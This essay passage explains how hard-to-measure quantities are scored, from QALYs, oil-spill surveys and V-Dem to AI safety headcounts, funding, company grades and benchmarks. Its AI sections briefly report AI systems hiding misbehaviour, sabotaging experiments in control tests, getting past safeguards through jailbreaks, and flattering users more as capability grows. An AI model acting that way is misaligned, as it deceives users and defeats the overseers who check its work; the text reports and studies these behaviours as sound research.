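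The weights also depend on whom the interviewers ask. People who have never had a condition tend to rate it as worse than patients do, partly because patients adapt to it. Using the public's lower weights makes a cure look more valuable and prolonging the lives of people who can't be cured look less valuable.

The most serious objection is about fairness. Ten more years for someone with a permanent condition weighted at 0.7 count as 7 QALYs, while the same ten years for a healthy person count as 10. Disability advocates argue that this treats some lives as worth less than others, and since 2010 US law has barred Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage. QALYs also count one extra year for each of ten people the same as ten extra years for one person, although many people would give priority to whoever is worst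 off. Getting more precise weights from better interviews would not answer either complaint, because both are about whether a health service should maximise total QALYs at all.

### The price of an oil spill

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled oil into Prince William Sound. Some of the damage had a price. A fisherman's loss, for example, is roughly the missing catch multiplied by the price of fish. But many Americans who would never visit the Sound valued its existence. Economists call this passive-use value, and it is hard to measure because it has almost no effect on what people buy.

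Contingent valuation tries to measure the value of a good without a price by surveying people about what they would pay for it. Interviewers describe a programme that would prevent some environmental damage, tell each respondent what it would cost their household, and ask them to vote for or against it. Random groups of respondents hear different prices. Suppose 70% would vote for the programme at $10, 50% at $30 and 25% at $60. Then 20% of households would pay at least $10 but less than $30, 25% would pay at least $30 but less than $60, and 25% would pay $60 or more. Counting each household at the lowest figure in its range, and the remaining 30% at zero, gives an average of $24.50, or $2.45 billion for 100 million households.

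The state of Alaska paid for a contingent valuation study after the Exxon Valdez spill. Carson (2012), who worked on it, recalls in *Contingent Valuation* that the questionnaire was 39 pages long, plus 24 pages of maps, photographs and display cards. The study estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion, or roughly $30 per household, to avoid a similar spill. Another estimate put the direct loss from cancelled recreation in the Sound at $4 million. Alaska shared the study with Exxon, and the two sides settled for about $3 billion, of which about $1 billion was for damage to natural resources and the rest for Exxon's response and restoration work. The similar figures do not prove that the survey determined the settlement, because the lawyers also disputed whether maritime law limited Exxon's liability and whether a court would accept a contingent valuation at all.

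Exxon then held a conference to present research it had sponsored for the case, which concluded that the method was unreliable. The government responded by appointing a panel, led by the Nobel laureate economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to advise the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993), the panel accepted that surveys tend to exaggerate what people would pay. In one study of strawberries, people's stated demand was sometimes 50% too high.

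The panel set out conditions for a reliable study but did not insist that every study meet all of them in full. Researchers should interview a random sample of people, preferably in person, and ask them to vote for or against paying a specific amount instead of naming a figure. They should describe the damage accurately, remind people of similar places that were not harmed and of what else they could do with the money, let them abstain, and ask why they voted as they did. When in doubt, researchers should choose the design that gives the lower value. For this reason the panel preferred to ask what people would pay to prevent a future spill, although the theoretically correct measure of past damage is the compensation people would accept for it. It said such studies could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment", and left judges and juries to decide how much weight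 to give them.

The panel also said it would consider a study unreliable if people's answers did not respond adequately to the size of the damage. It had in mind a study in which researchers asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds, and varied the number of birds. On average, people offered as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. If those answers were real valuations, each bird would be worth a hundredth as much when 200,000 were saved as when 2,000 were.

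This is called insensitivity to scope, and it raises doubts about construct validity. Critics suspect that people are expressing approval of a good cause, or buying the "warm glow" of having helped, rather than valuing the birds. Defenders of the method blamed the wording. Respondents had learned that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 were "about 2%", so the programmes may have sounded equally small. The panel accepted that the wording might matter but was not convinced, because people who would pay a good deal to save the first 2,000 birds should still be willing to pay something for another 198,000. It argued that internal consistency matters more here than in most surveys because there is usually no market price to check the answers against.

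The argument continued in 2012, when an economics journal published Carson's article alongside one by Hausman (2012). Neither author was neutral, as Carson had worked on Alaska's study and Hausman had edited the volume of research from Exxon's conference. Hausman thought that respondents were "essentially inventing their answers on the fly", and that contingent valuation should have "zero weight" in public decisions until its long-standing problems were solved. In an earlier article, Diamond and Hausman had asked whether answers add up, that is, whether what people would pay for one programme, plus what they would pay for a second once they had the first, equals what they would pay for both together. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed such tests, and they thought this was because respondents had no real preferences, which better interviews could not fix.

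Carson replied that some of these anomalies also occur when people spend real money. For example, people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the gap is about as large in markets as in surveys. He also argued that the order in which people value several programmes should affect their answers, because each one leaves them with less money for the next. This is a reasonable defence against some of the evidence, but it does not explain the bird results, because each group of people considered a programme of only one size. Carson's better argument is that the alternatives also imply a value. A government that leaves passive use out of a cost-benefit analysis implicitly values it at zero, and one that simply bans an activity implicitly treats the value as limitless. Hausman preferred to rely on experts and the political process, but they would have to make the same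 trade-off. In *From Hopeless to Curious?*, Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) answered Hausman's criticisms in more detail but presented the debate as still open.

Hypothetical answers can help predict what people will buy, even when taking them literally gives poor predictions. Bernheim, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2013), in *Do Hypothetical Choices and Non-Choice Ratings Reveal Preferences?*, offered people snacks for 25 or 75 cents and tried to predict sales at one price from sales at the other. Taking people's hypothetical answers literally gave worse predictions than assuming that the price made no difference. But when the researchers combined those answers with other ratings, and used real purchases to learn how they related to behaviour, the average predicted change in demand was within a few percent of the actual change. This correction needs data on some real choices, and there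 are very few for passive use.

### Scoring democracy

People disagree about what democracy is beyond rule by the people, so political scientists can't start from an agreed definition when they measure it. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, publishes scores for 182 countries. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven principles of democracy. V-Dem has a full index for five of them, and its researchers say they found no defensible way to fully measure the other two, majority rule and consensus.

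The most basic index measures electoral democracy. It has five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials, voting rights, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. V-Dem combines them as follows:

index = ½ × (product of the five scores) + ½ × (weighted average of the five scores)

In the weighted average, elected officials and voting rights each count for one eighth, and the other three components each count for one quarter. Suppose a country scores 1 on everything except clean elections, where it scores 0.2. Its weighted average is 0.8, which seems too high for a country that rigs its elections. The product of its scores is 0.2, which doesn't reflect the freedoms its citizens do have. The index is the midpoint, 0.5. Choosing the midpoint is a judgement about what democracy means, but Coppedge and colleagues show that it makes little difference to how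 countries compare, since the index correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternative formulas.

Many of the underlying scores come from experts. For example, V-Dem asks them to rate a country's freedom from political killings on a scale from 0 (killings are systematic) to 4 (there are none). It aims for at least five experts per country for each question, most of them nationals or residents of that country. The experts work independently, and V-Dem keeps their names secret, partly to protect them from repressive governments and partly because some countries have reasons to influence their scores.

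These ratings are ordinal, and experts may use the categories differently. In Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, the example is that Mary's "somewhat" may be Bob's "mostly". The model assumes that each country has a true level, z, on a continuous scale, which experts perceive with some error. Each expert then gives a rating according to their own thresholds:

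chance of a given rating = Φ((upper threshold − z) ÷ σ) − Φ((lower threshold − z) ÷ σ)

Here σ is the typical size of the expert's errors, and Φ is again the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. Suppose a country's true level is 0.8 and both experts have a σ of 0.5. Mary rates a country as 3, or "mostly respected", when she perceives a level between 0.5 and 1.5. Bob rates it as 2, or "somewhat respected", when he perceives a level between 0 and 1. Mary then has a 64% chance of giving a 3, and Bob has a 60% chance of giving a 2. They will probably give different ratings even though neither has a higher opinion of the country than the other.

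V-Dem uses the ratings to estimate the country's level, the experts' thresholds and the size of their errors, and it gives more weight to more reliable experts. But if every expert rated only one country, V-Dem couldn't tell a strict expert from a badly governed country. So about 600 experts have also rated a second country over a long period, and many rate short descriptions of imaginary countries, called anchoring vignettes.

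The model clearly separates the Nazi occupation of the Netherlands from other periods in its estimates of political killings. Simple averages of the experts' ratings also fall during the occupation, but their 95% intervals are so wide that they overlap with those of every other period. An earlier version of the model wrongly lowered the country's estimate for 2013–14, the only period in which every expert agreed that there were no political killings. It started from the assumption that each country was average, and there were too few ratings to overcome this. V-Dem now starts from the experts' average rating instead, so where it has little data for comparing experts, it largely assumes they use the scale in the same way. Pemstein and colleagues list this as a weakness.

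V-Dem publishes a range with each estimate, which has a 68% probability of containing the true value if the model is right. V-Dem says that if two ranges do not overlap, it is confident that measurement error did not cause the difference. This test is fairly lenient, because two equally wide ranges with independent errors would fail to overlap about 16% of the time even if there were no real difference.

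Coppedge and colleagues also check V-Dem against older indices. V-Dem's electoral index correlates at 0.85 with Polity and 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights scores. They doubt the validity of those indices too, so they don't treat agreement as proof. They also tested whether experts' personal characteristics predict their ratings, and found a consistent effect only for country of origin, with experts judging their own countries more harshly.

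V-Dem and other expert-based indices had shown democracy declining around the world, but *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) examined objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the past decade. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, or that leaders might be undermining democracy in subtler ways, and they could not rule out a decline that only expert judgement would detect. V-Dem's model can't tell these explanations apart. It corrects for experts who are consistently strict and for random mistakes, but Pemstein and colleagues say that it largely assumes away other kinds of bias. If most experts became more pessimistic in the same years, their scores would fall together and look like a real decline.

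*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports that, in a survey of experts on American democracy, those who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the others. This is some evidence against bias, but it is indirect, since all the experts might have become more pessimistic together. Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, argues that the dispute is partly about what "objective" means, and distinguishes three aspects of objectivity. Counting election results involves less judgement than rating them, but somebody still has to decide that those results are what democracy consists of.

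### What made the numbers usable

All of these researchers defined what they wanted to measure before measuring it, in terms specific enough for critics to challenge. The bird study damaged contingent valuation because the method is meant to measure what people would pay for a particular programme. If it were meant only to measure concern for the environment, the same answers would have been unremarkable.

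How good each number had to be also depended on the decision it was used for. A health service needs a limit it can apply consistently to hundreds of treatments, so a crude weight suits it better than one that changes from case to case. A court can start from a rough figure because both sides will challenge it. People use V-Dem's scores for purposes its researchers can't foresee, so the ranges around the scores matter more. V-Dem also publishes the individual experts' ratings so that others can analyse them differently.

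None of these fields could compare its numbers with true values, so they tested their methods on cases where they knew what the answer should look like. For example, people should be willing to pay more to protect more birds, they should buy about as many strawberries as they say they will, and experts should put imaginary countries in a sensible order. Passing such tests is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, but failing them is strong evidence against the method.

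Fixed reference points helped as well. Arrow and colleagues observed that surveys are better at estimating the relative value people place on things than the absolute value. They proposed that the government value a few standard oil spills, from small to large, so that respondents in later surveys could judge whether preventing a new spill was worth more or less than preventing Standard Spill A. QALYs use full health and death as reference points, and V-Dem uses the imaginary countries.

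## What do headcounts, spending and company ratings show?

People trying to measure AI safety often start with what is easiest to count, such as researchers, money and papers. Each total depends on the definition of safety, and a stricter definition can shrink it by a factor of ten or more.

### Researchers, money and papers

The most detailed headcount is in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed every organisation he could find that works on AI safety, then guessed intuitively from its staff page, LinkedIn and published work how many people it employs on safety full time. He estimated that about 600 people do technical research and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy, up from his 2022 estimates of 300 and 100.

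These totals are probably too low. McAleese counted 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but he only included teams that work full time on technical safety. Large companies also employ many people who work on it some of the time. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese had also raised his figures for past years, and suggested that the true number today might be 50% to 100% higher. McAleese replied that he had revised the figures partly because he changed his method.

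The new method also affects the growth rate, because it assumes that each organisation has always been its present size. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. This overstates past headcounts, so the growth rate of 21% a year for technical researchers is probably too low. His 2022 and 2025 totals imply 26%, but that figure is probably too high because he had missed some organisations in 2022. A third commenter estimated that the number of capability researchers grows by 30–40% a year. If that is right, safety researchers are a shrinking share of the field.

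AI companies could disclose how many people they have working on safety, but they mostly haven't. The Future of Life Institute surveyed nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, and asked how many of their technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" people, who work on preventing jailbreaks and filtering harmful content. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named teams but didn't say how many people were in them. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) had to make a rough estimate, and concluded that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

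Spending is even harder to add up. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving as by far the biggest philanthropic funder, with 184 grants listed for 2025 in its fund for advanced AI. Longview, which advises donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025. The bulletin estimates Longview's 2026 total by doubling the increase in a running total on its website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. This gives about $354 million, but one large gift in the spring would make the estimate far too high. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million.

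Spending totals also depend on which grants count as safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants, or $34 million, under AI. It assigns each of 89 organisations to one or two causes based on their websites. The choice matters more for the OpenAI Foundation, which promised in March 2026 to spend at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. That focus includes foundational safety research, but also testing and industry standards, and the foundation funds health as well. Its safety spending would far exceed that of most other funders if all of this counted, but might be small if only the safety research did. Older totals used a narrow definition. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, for example, counts only research on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and cites an estimate that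 the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019.

*A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy, previously the main source of outside money, around 2023, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. It also finds a large mismatch between funding and research attention. Interpretability, the attempt to understand how models work internally, receives about 37 times more scientific attention than its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Part of this gap may arise because grant data exclude the salaries companies pay their own staff, such as Anthropic's 40 researchers, whom McAleese lists under interpretability. Companies' own spending may well be the largest part of the total, but they rarely publish it.

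Papers are easier to count. One project had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 2,328 (4.2%) as safety papers. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, not yet including NeurIPS).

This count uses a broad definition. It includes 657 papers on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, and many alignment training methods also make chatbots more useful. The topics closer to the fear that a model might secretly work against people account for 156 papers, or 0.3% of everything the conferences accepted. These topics are testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring, deception, controlling untrustworthy models, and building deliberately flawed models to study. The count leaves out blog posts, preprints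 and company reports, where much safety research appears.

Most of the growth in papers comes from outside the organisations usually associated with AI safety. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a verified link to a specialist safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the project could retrieve. The increases in papers and in McAleese's headcount therefore probably reflect largely different groups of people.

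Even a perfect count would measure effort, which doesn't reliably produce results. New researchers need supervision, and safety organisations are short of senior people to provide it, so the field can grow faster than its ability to train people. More papers don't necessarily mean more reliable knowledge either, given the lack of independent replication in Navaie's small sample. As the topic becomes more popular, authors may also start describing their existing work as safety research, which would raise the share of safety papers without any change in the research itself.

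### Is alignment harder than steam engines?

Some people have tried to estimate how much work is left. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how difficult alignment might be. It runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P vs NP (a problem about the limits of computation) in between. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to place alignment on this scale by comparing person-years (one person working full time for a year).

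Its author first had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate the total effort behind each landmark, which came to 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for making steam engines reasonably safe between about 1700 and 1900, and 3.3 to 3.7 million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo. The author then asked ChatGPT and several versions of Claude how much work had gone into AI safety and alignment since 2001, counting part-time contributors as a fraction of a person if they spent more than a quarter of their time on it. Combining the lowest and highest answers, and adding some relevant research on how language models learn, gave 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a geometric mean of about 10,000.

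The next step was to ask how far the other two fields had got after the same amount of work:

| Person-years of work | Steam engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870: the outline of a solution was clear, but 75–88% of the work remained | 1945: V-2 rockets had hit London |
| 10,000 | 1880–1890: close to finished | About 1950: the US had test-fired captured V-2s |
| 27,000 | 1895 or later: almost finished, or finished | 1954: a US test missile had flown 200 miles |

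The author thought alignment was less advanced than steam engine safety had been at this stage but more advanced than rocketry, and guessed that the work was 10–20% done. The author considered alignment harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than the Apollo program. The author wanted the field to more than double its growth rate, thinking that advanced AI might be only 5–20 years away and that alignment would very likely not be ready in time.

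The estimates of past work are the weakest part of this analysis. In two attempts to go beyond McAleese's data, Claude's estimate was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and ChatGPT's was 12,000 to 26,000. The estimates differed mainly in how much they scaled up McAleese's figures to correct for what he had left out, and the author could not find a clear reason for the gap. The low end of the final range is still plausible. If the number of technical researchers grew by 21% a year to reach 604 in 2025, they did about 3,500 person-years of work in total.

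The comparison also depends on what counts as work on steam engine safety and Apollo. The steam engine total includes 10,000 to 20,000 person-years of work by boiler inspectors, who mostly enforced known rules. Without them, the total falls to between 2,600 and 9,500, and alignment may already have taken more effort than steam engine safety did. The Apollo total is also too large for a fair comparison, because it covers all the work on rockets and spacecraft, while the alignment figure covers only safety.

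More importantly, the 10–20% figure is the author's judgement of the field's progress, not a result calculated from the person-years. The total work needed is the work done so far divided by the share complete. With 3,600 to 27,000 person-years done and 10–20% complete, the total could be anywhere from 18,000 to 270,000 person-years.

Much of the author's optimism comes from today's AI systems being language models, which learn about human values from text. Researchers once feared that they would have to write those values down in a form a computer could use, a real difficulty that now looks much smaller. But the author acknowledges that the main danger is an AI that understands what people want and doesn't care. A model's knowledge of human values is therefore weak evidence that the harder part of the work is 10–20% done.

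The essay also assumes that alignment resembles most safety engineering, in which people add precautions until the result is safe enough. Some researchers think it needs a new idea that few people, if any, are working on. In that case, person-years would be a poor measure of progress. When the essay appeared, mathematicians had put an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P vs NP without settling it. Roughly the same effort had given steam engineers the outline of a solution. The author doubts that alignment is like P vs NP but can't rule it out. The argument is good evidence that alignment is not trivial, since it remains unfinished after so much work, but the figure of 10–20% is better read as one well-informed person's opinion.

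### Measuring research that AI does

Headcounts will become less informative as AI systems do more of the research. By early 2026, AI was generating half of the new code at Google. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this change. Several bear on safety, but most of the 14 would need new surveys, software or reporting systems.

AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, because progress on safety is harder to measure, especially if a model is trying to hide its misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest three ways to compare these speedups. Researchers could test AI systems on both kinds of research task, although current tests mostly cover software engineering and include little safety research. They could also run randomised experiments that compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working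 together, but this is expensive. The cheapest option is to ask staff how much faster AI makes them, and to compare the answers of safety and pretraining teams.

People are poor judges of their own productivity. They may overestimate the benefit of a new tool or, once they are used to it, stop noticing how much it helps. But if safety and pretraining teams make the same errors, the difference between their answers could still be informative.

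A second metric is how researchers spend their time. Software would recognise what is on a researcher's screen and record how many hours they spend on tasks such as writing code, designing experiments or checking the output of AI systems. A rising share of time spent on checking would show that people are still supervising the work. But the software would count an hour of tired skimming the same as an hour of careful reading, and staff may object to the monitoring.

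The remaining safety metrics concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose AI systems write 1,000 pieces of code a week, 20 of them have a serious defect, and reviewers catch 15. If the systems start writing 3,000 pieces at the same quality and reviewers still catch only 15 defects, the number that get through rises from 5 to 45. Companies could track this by checking random samples of AI-written work for defects, and by recording how closely people had reviewed the work and how long the defects went unnoticed. They could also list what AI systems may do without human approval, survey how much AI contributes to major decisions such as starting a training run, and test how often their defences catch an AI system instructed to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting. It would be especially worrying if defects and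 AI's role in major decisions both increased.

Few of these numbers are informative on their own. A drop in the number of researchers could mean that AI is doing the work well, that fewer people are left to check it, or that a company has less money. Headcounts might even rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable as long as some tasks still need them.

Companies would be least willing to publish the most useful metrics. Chan and colleagues rate test scores as easy to collect and not very sensitive, whereas defects that escape review are harder to measure and could embarrass a company. Left to themselves, companies would probably publish the least informative metrics, much as Hubbard's clients measured what mattered least. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

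### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to judge companies by what they have made public. The July 2026 edition of its index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators include scores on safety benchmarks and whether a company has a whistleblowing policy.

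The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and the survey. They gave it to a panel of seven experts, including Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Each expert gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The experts did not grade each indicator separately or use fixed weights, so a reviewer could let a single failure outweigh everything else in a domain.

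Grades convert to numbers on the US scale, in which A is 4, B is 3 and F is 0, with steps of about 0.3 for plus and minus. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. Existential safety, with four indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, with ten. These are the results, with each company's score from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out in December 2025:

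| Company | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
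| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The top three companies scored well above the rest and were the same in both editions, but small differences in score mean much less. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 boundary, and one passage of the institute's report still gives it a C+. If all seven experts grade one of the six domains and one expert raises a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score rises by about 0.024. If only five experts grade the domain, it rises by 0.033, which is more than OpenAI lost. The institute doesn't publish individual grades or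 how much the reviewers disagreed, so outsiders can't apply the kind of model that V-Dem uses to distinguish strict grading from poor performance.

### Are the grades comparable between editions?

The institute keeps its indicators "largely stable" so that readers can follow each company over time. But between December and July, two experts left the panel and one joined, reducing it from eight to seven. The institute also added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. It also began covering Mistral, so a company's rank can change even if its practices do not. The first edition, in 2024, covered only six companies.

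Participation in the survey also changed. Meta, which had not returned it for the previous edition, did so in 2026 and rose from sixth to fourth. xAI did the opposite and fell from fourth to seventh. Returning the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give reviewers more to credit, so the index partly measures how far a company cooperates with it. The survey is unlikely to explain the whole change, because Meta also published a more detailed safety framework, while reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of minors.

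The institute acknowledges a broader version of this problem. It relies mostly on public information, can't check companies' claims, and can't easily tell a company that does little from one that says little. Reviewers disagreed, for example, about how to judge companies with no published whistleblowing policy and no reported retaliation. Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary commitments, partly because binding regulations cover some of the same issues. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law, but each reviewer decides how much allowance to make for it.

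Information sharing is the domain where the grades can be compared with an outside source. Six of the eight companies in both editions got a lower grade for it in July than in December. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that AI developers became less transparent in 2025, after improving the year before. The periods only partly overlap, but this is some reason to think the decline is real and the panel did not simply become stricter.

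Mistral, a French company, came last, and it disagrees with the premise of the index. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the risks of the most advanced AI and sometimes dismissed them. A company that doesn't believe in extreme risks has little reason to publish a plan for them, and it gets an F for existential safety without one. This disagreement also affects the grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks, which largely concern extreme risks.

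Mistral has a fair point if the index is meant to cover only the harm companies do now. The experts on the panel may also share a concern about extreme risk that other experts don't have, and the institute accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements. But this doesn't explain Mistral's F for current harms, where its models did much worse on safety benchmarks than most others. DeepSeek did at least as well as Mistral in every domain, so Mistral would still come last if existential safety were left out.

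The finding that received the most attention doesn't depend on the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all committed to stop if their models approached certain danger thresholds, whatever their competitors did. According to the institute, all four have since weakened or dropped those commitments. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding and with the point that governments had not yet created a lasting alternative.

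The companies might reply that pausing alone achieves little if others continue. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if other well-resourced companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Whether or not this position is reasonable, anyone can check the change by comparing the old and new versions of the companies' documents, so it is firmer evidence than an average of expert opinions.

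One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, because reviewers found the framework the most detailed among the nine companies, with clear definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. Both judgements are defensible, but a reader who saw only the grade would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

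## What do scores on AI safety tests measure?

The AI Safety Index panel based its grades partly on safety benchmarks, and Mistral's low scores on them help explain its F for current harms. Most of these benchmarks turn a model's responses to harmful requests, tricky questions or simulated tasks into a precise number that anyone can compare across models. It is less clear what the number measures, because it can depend as much on the model's general capability or the designers' choice of formula as on how safely the model behaves.

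### Scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far safety benchmarks merely track capability. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, had urged safety researchers to adopt metrics two years earlier.

They started with 26 chat models and twelve ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then combined the twelve into one number:

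capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, which in practice favours the benchmarks that agree best with the rest. The resulting single score captured about 71% of the variation in the twelve sets of scores. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger models, got 4.85, and a tiny Qwen model got −7.56.

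Ren and colleagues then collected the same models' scores on safety benchmarks, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For each benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation between its scores and the capabilities scores. This correlation is 1 if both sets of scores rank the models in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

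| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognises right and wrong in everyday situations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives replies that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoids social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
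| Resists jailbreaks (attempts to get past its safeguards) | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Doesn't repeat the user's opinions back to them | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with a combined capability score. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and Epoch AI has found a median of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA look much like two more tests of capability. This comparison slightly overstates the similarity, because a combined score is less noisy than a single test and tends to correlate better with other tests. But TruthfulQA scores also correlated at 0.83 with the amount of computation used to train the model, so a developer could probably improve them just by training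 a bigger model.

Some safety scores improved with capability, while others got worse. More capable models flattered users more, which fits GPT-4o's excessive flattery a year later. They also knew more that could help someone build a weapon. So capability does not simply make models safer or more dangerous overall.

### How the formula changes the answer

Scores on two versions of the same test can have opposite correlations with capability. BBQ, a test of bias, includes questions such as which of two patients, one slim and one obese, has had healthy habits recently. When the text gives no evidence, a model that picks either patient is relying on a stereotype, and scores on these questions had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. Other versions of the questions supply the missing facts, so they test reading comprehension, and scores on them had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. BBQ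 includes these versions for comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind has reported them as a safety metric.

Calibration is another example. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and what turned out to be true. For questions that a model gets either right or wrong, it splits into two parts:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

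The Brier score is the sum of two parts, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and accuracy multiplied by one minus accuracy. Both are averaged over the different levels of confidence, and lower is better. A model that is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 95% sure but right only 85% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.1275, or about 0.14. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, whereas a measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score is a good way to compare calibration methods on one model, but it is misleading for comparing the calibration of different models.

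### The verdict on alignment theory

Ren and colleagues also concluded that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research on machine learning. By alignment theory they mean chains of abstract argument that start from the dangers of advanced AI and end with advice about what to study. Their main evidence is that such arguments did not predict how scores on safety tests correlate with capability. One such argument is that resistance to attack is separate from intelligence, just as a person's resistance to poison is. This should apply to any test that uses inputs designed to fool a model, but the older tests of this type had correlations of 0.46 to 0.82 with capability, while three jailbreak tests had correlations of −0.28 to −0.43.

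This is a good reason to measure a correlation instead of guessing it, but it hardly justifies the verdict. Ren and colleagues wrote the arguments for and against each research area themselves, under headings that label the arguments dubious. They did not collect theorists' predictions in advance and count how many failed. One argument on their list held up fairly well: understanding other people's feelings is different from caring about them, and sociopaths can know what is moral without being inclined to do it. In the study, more capable models knew more about ethics but did not behave better.

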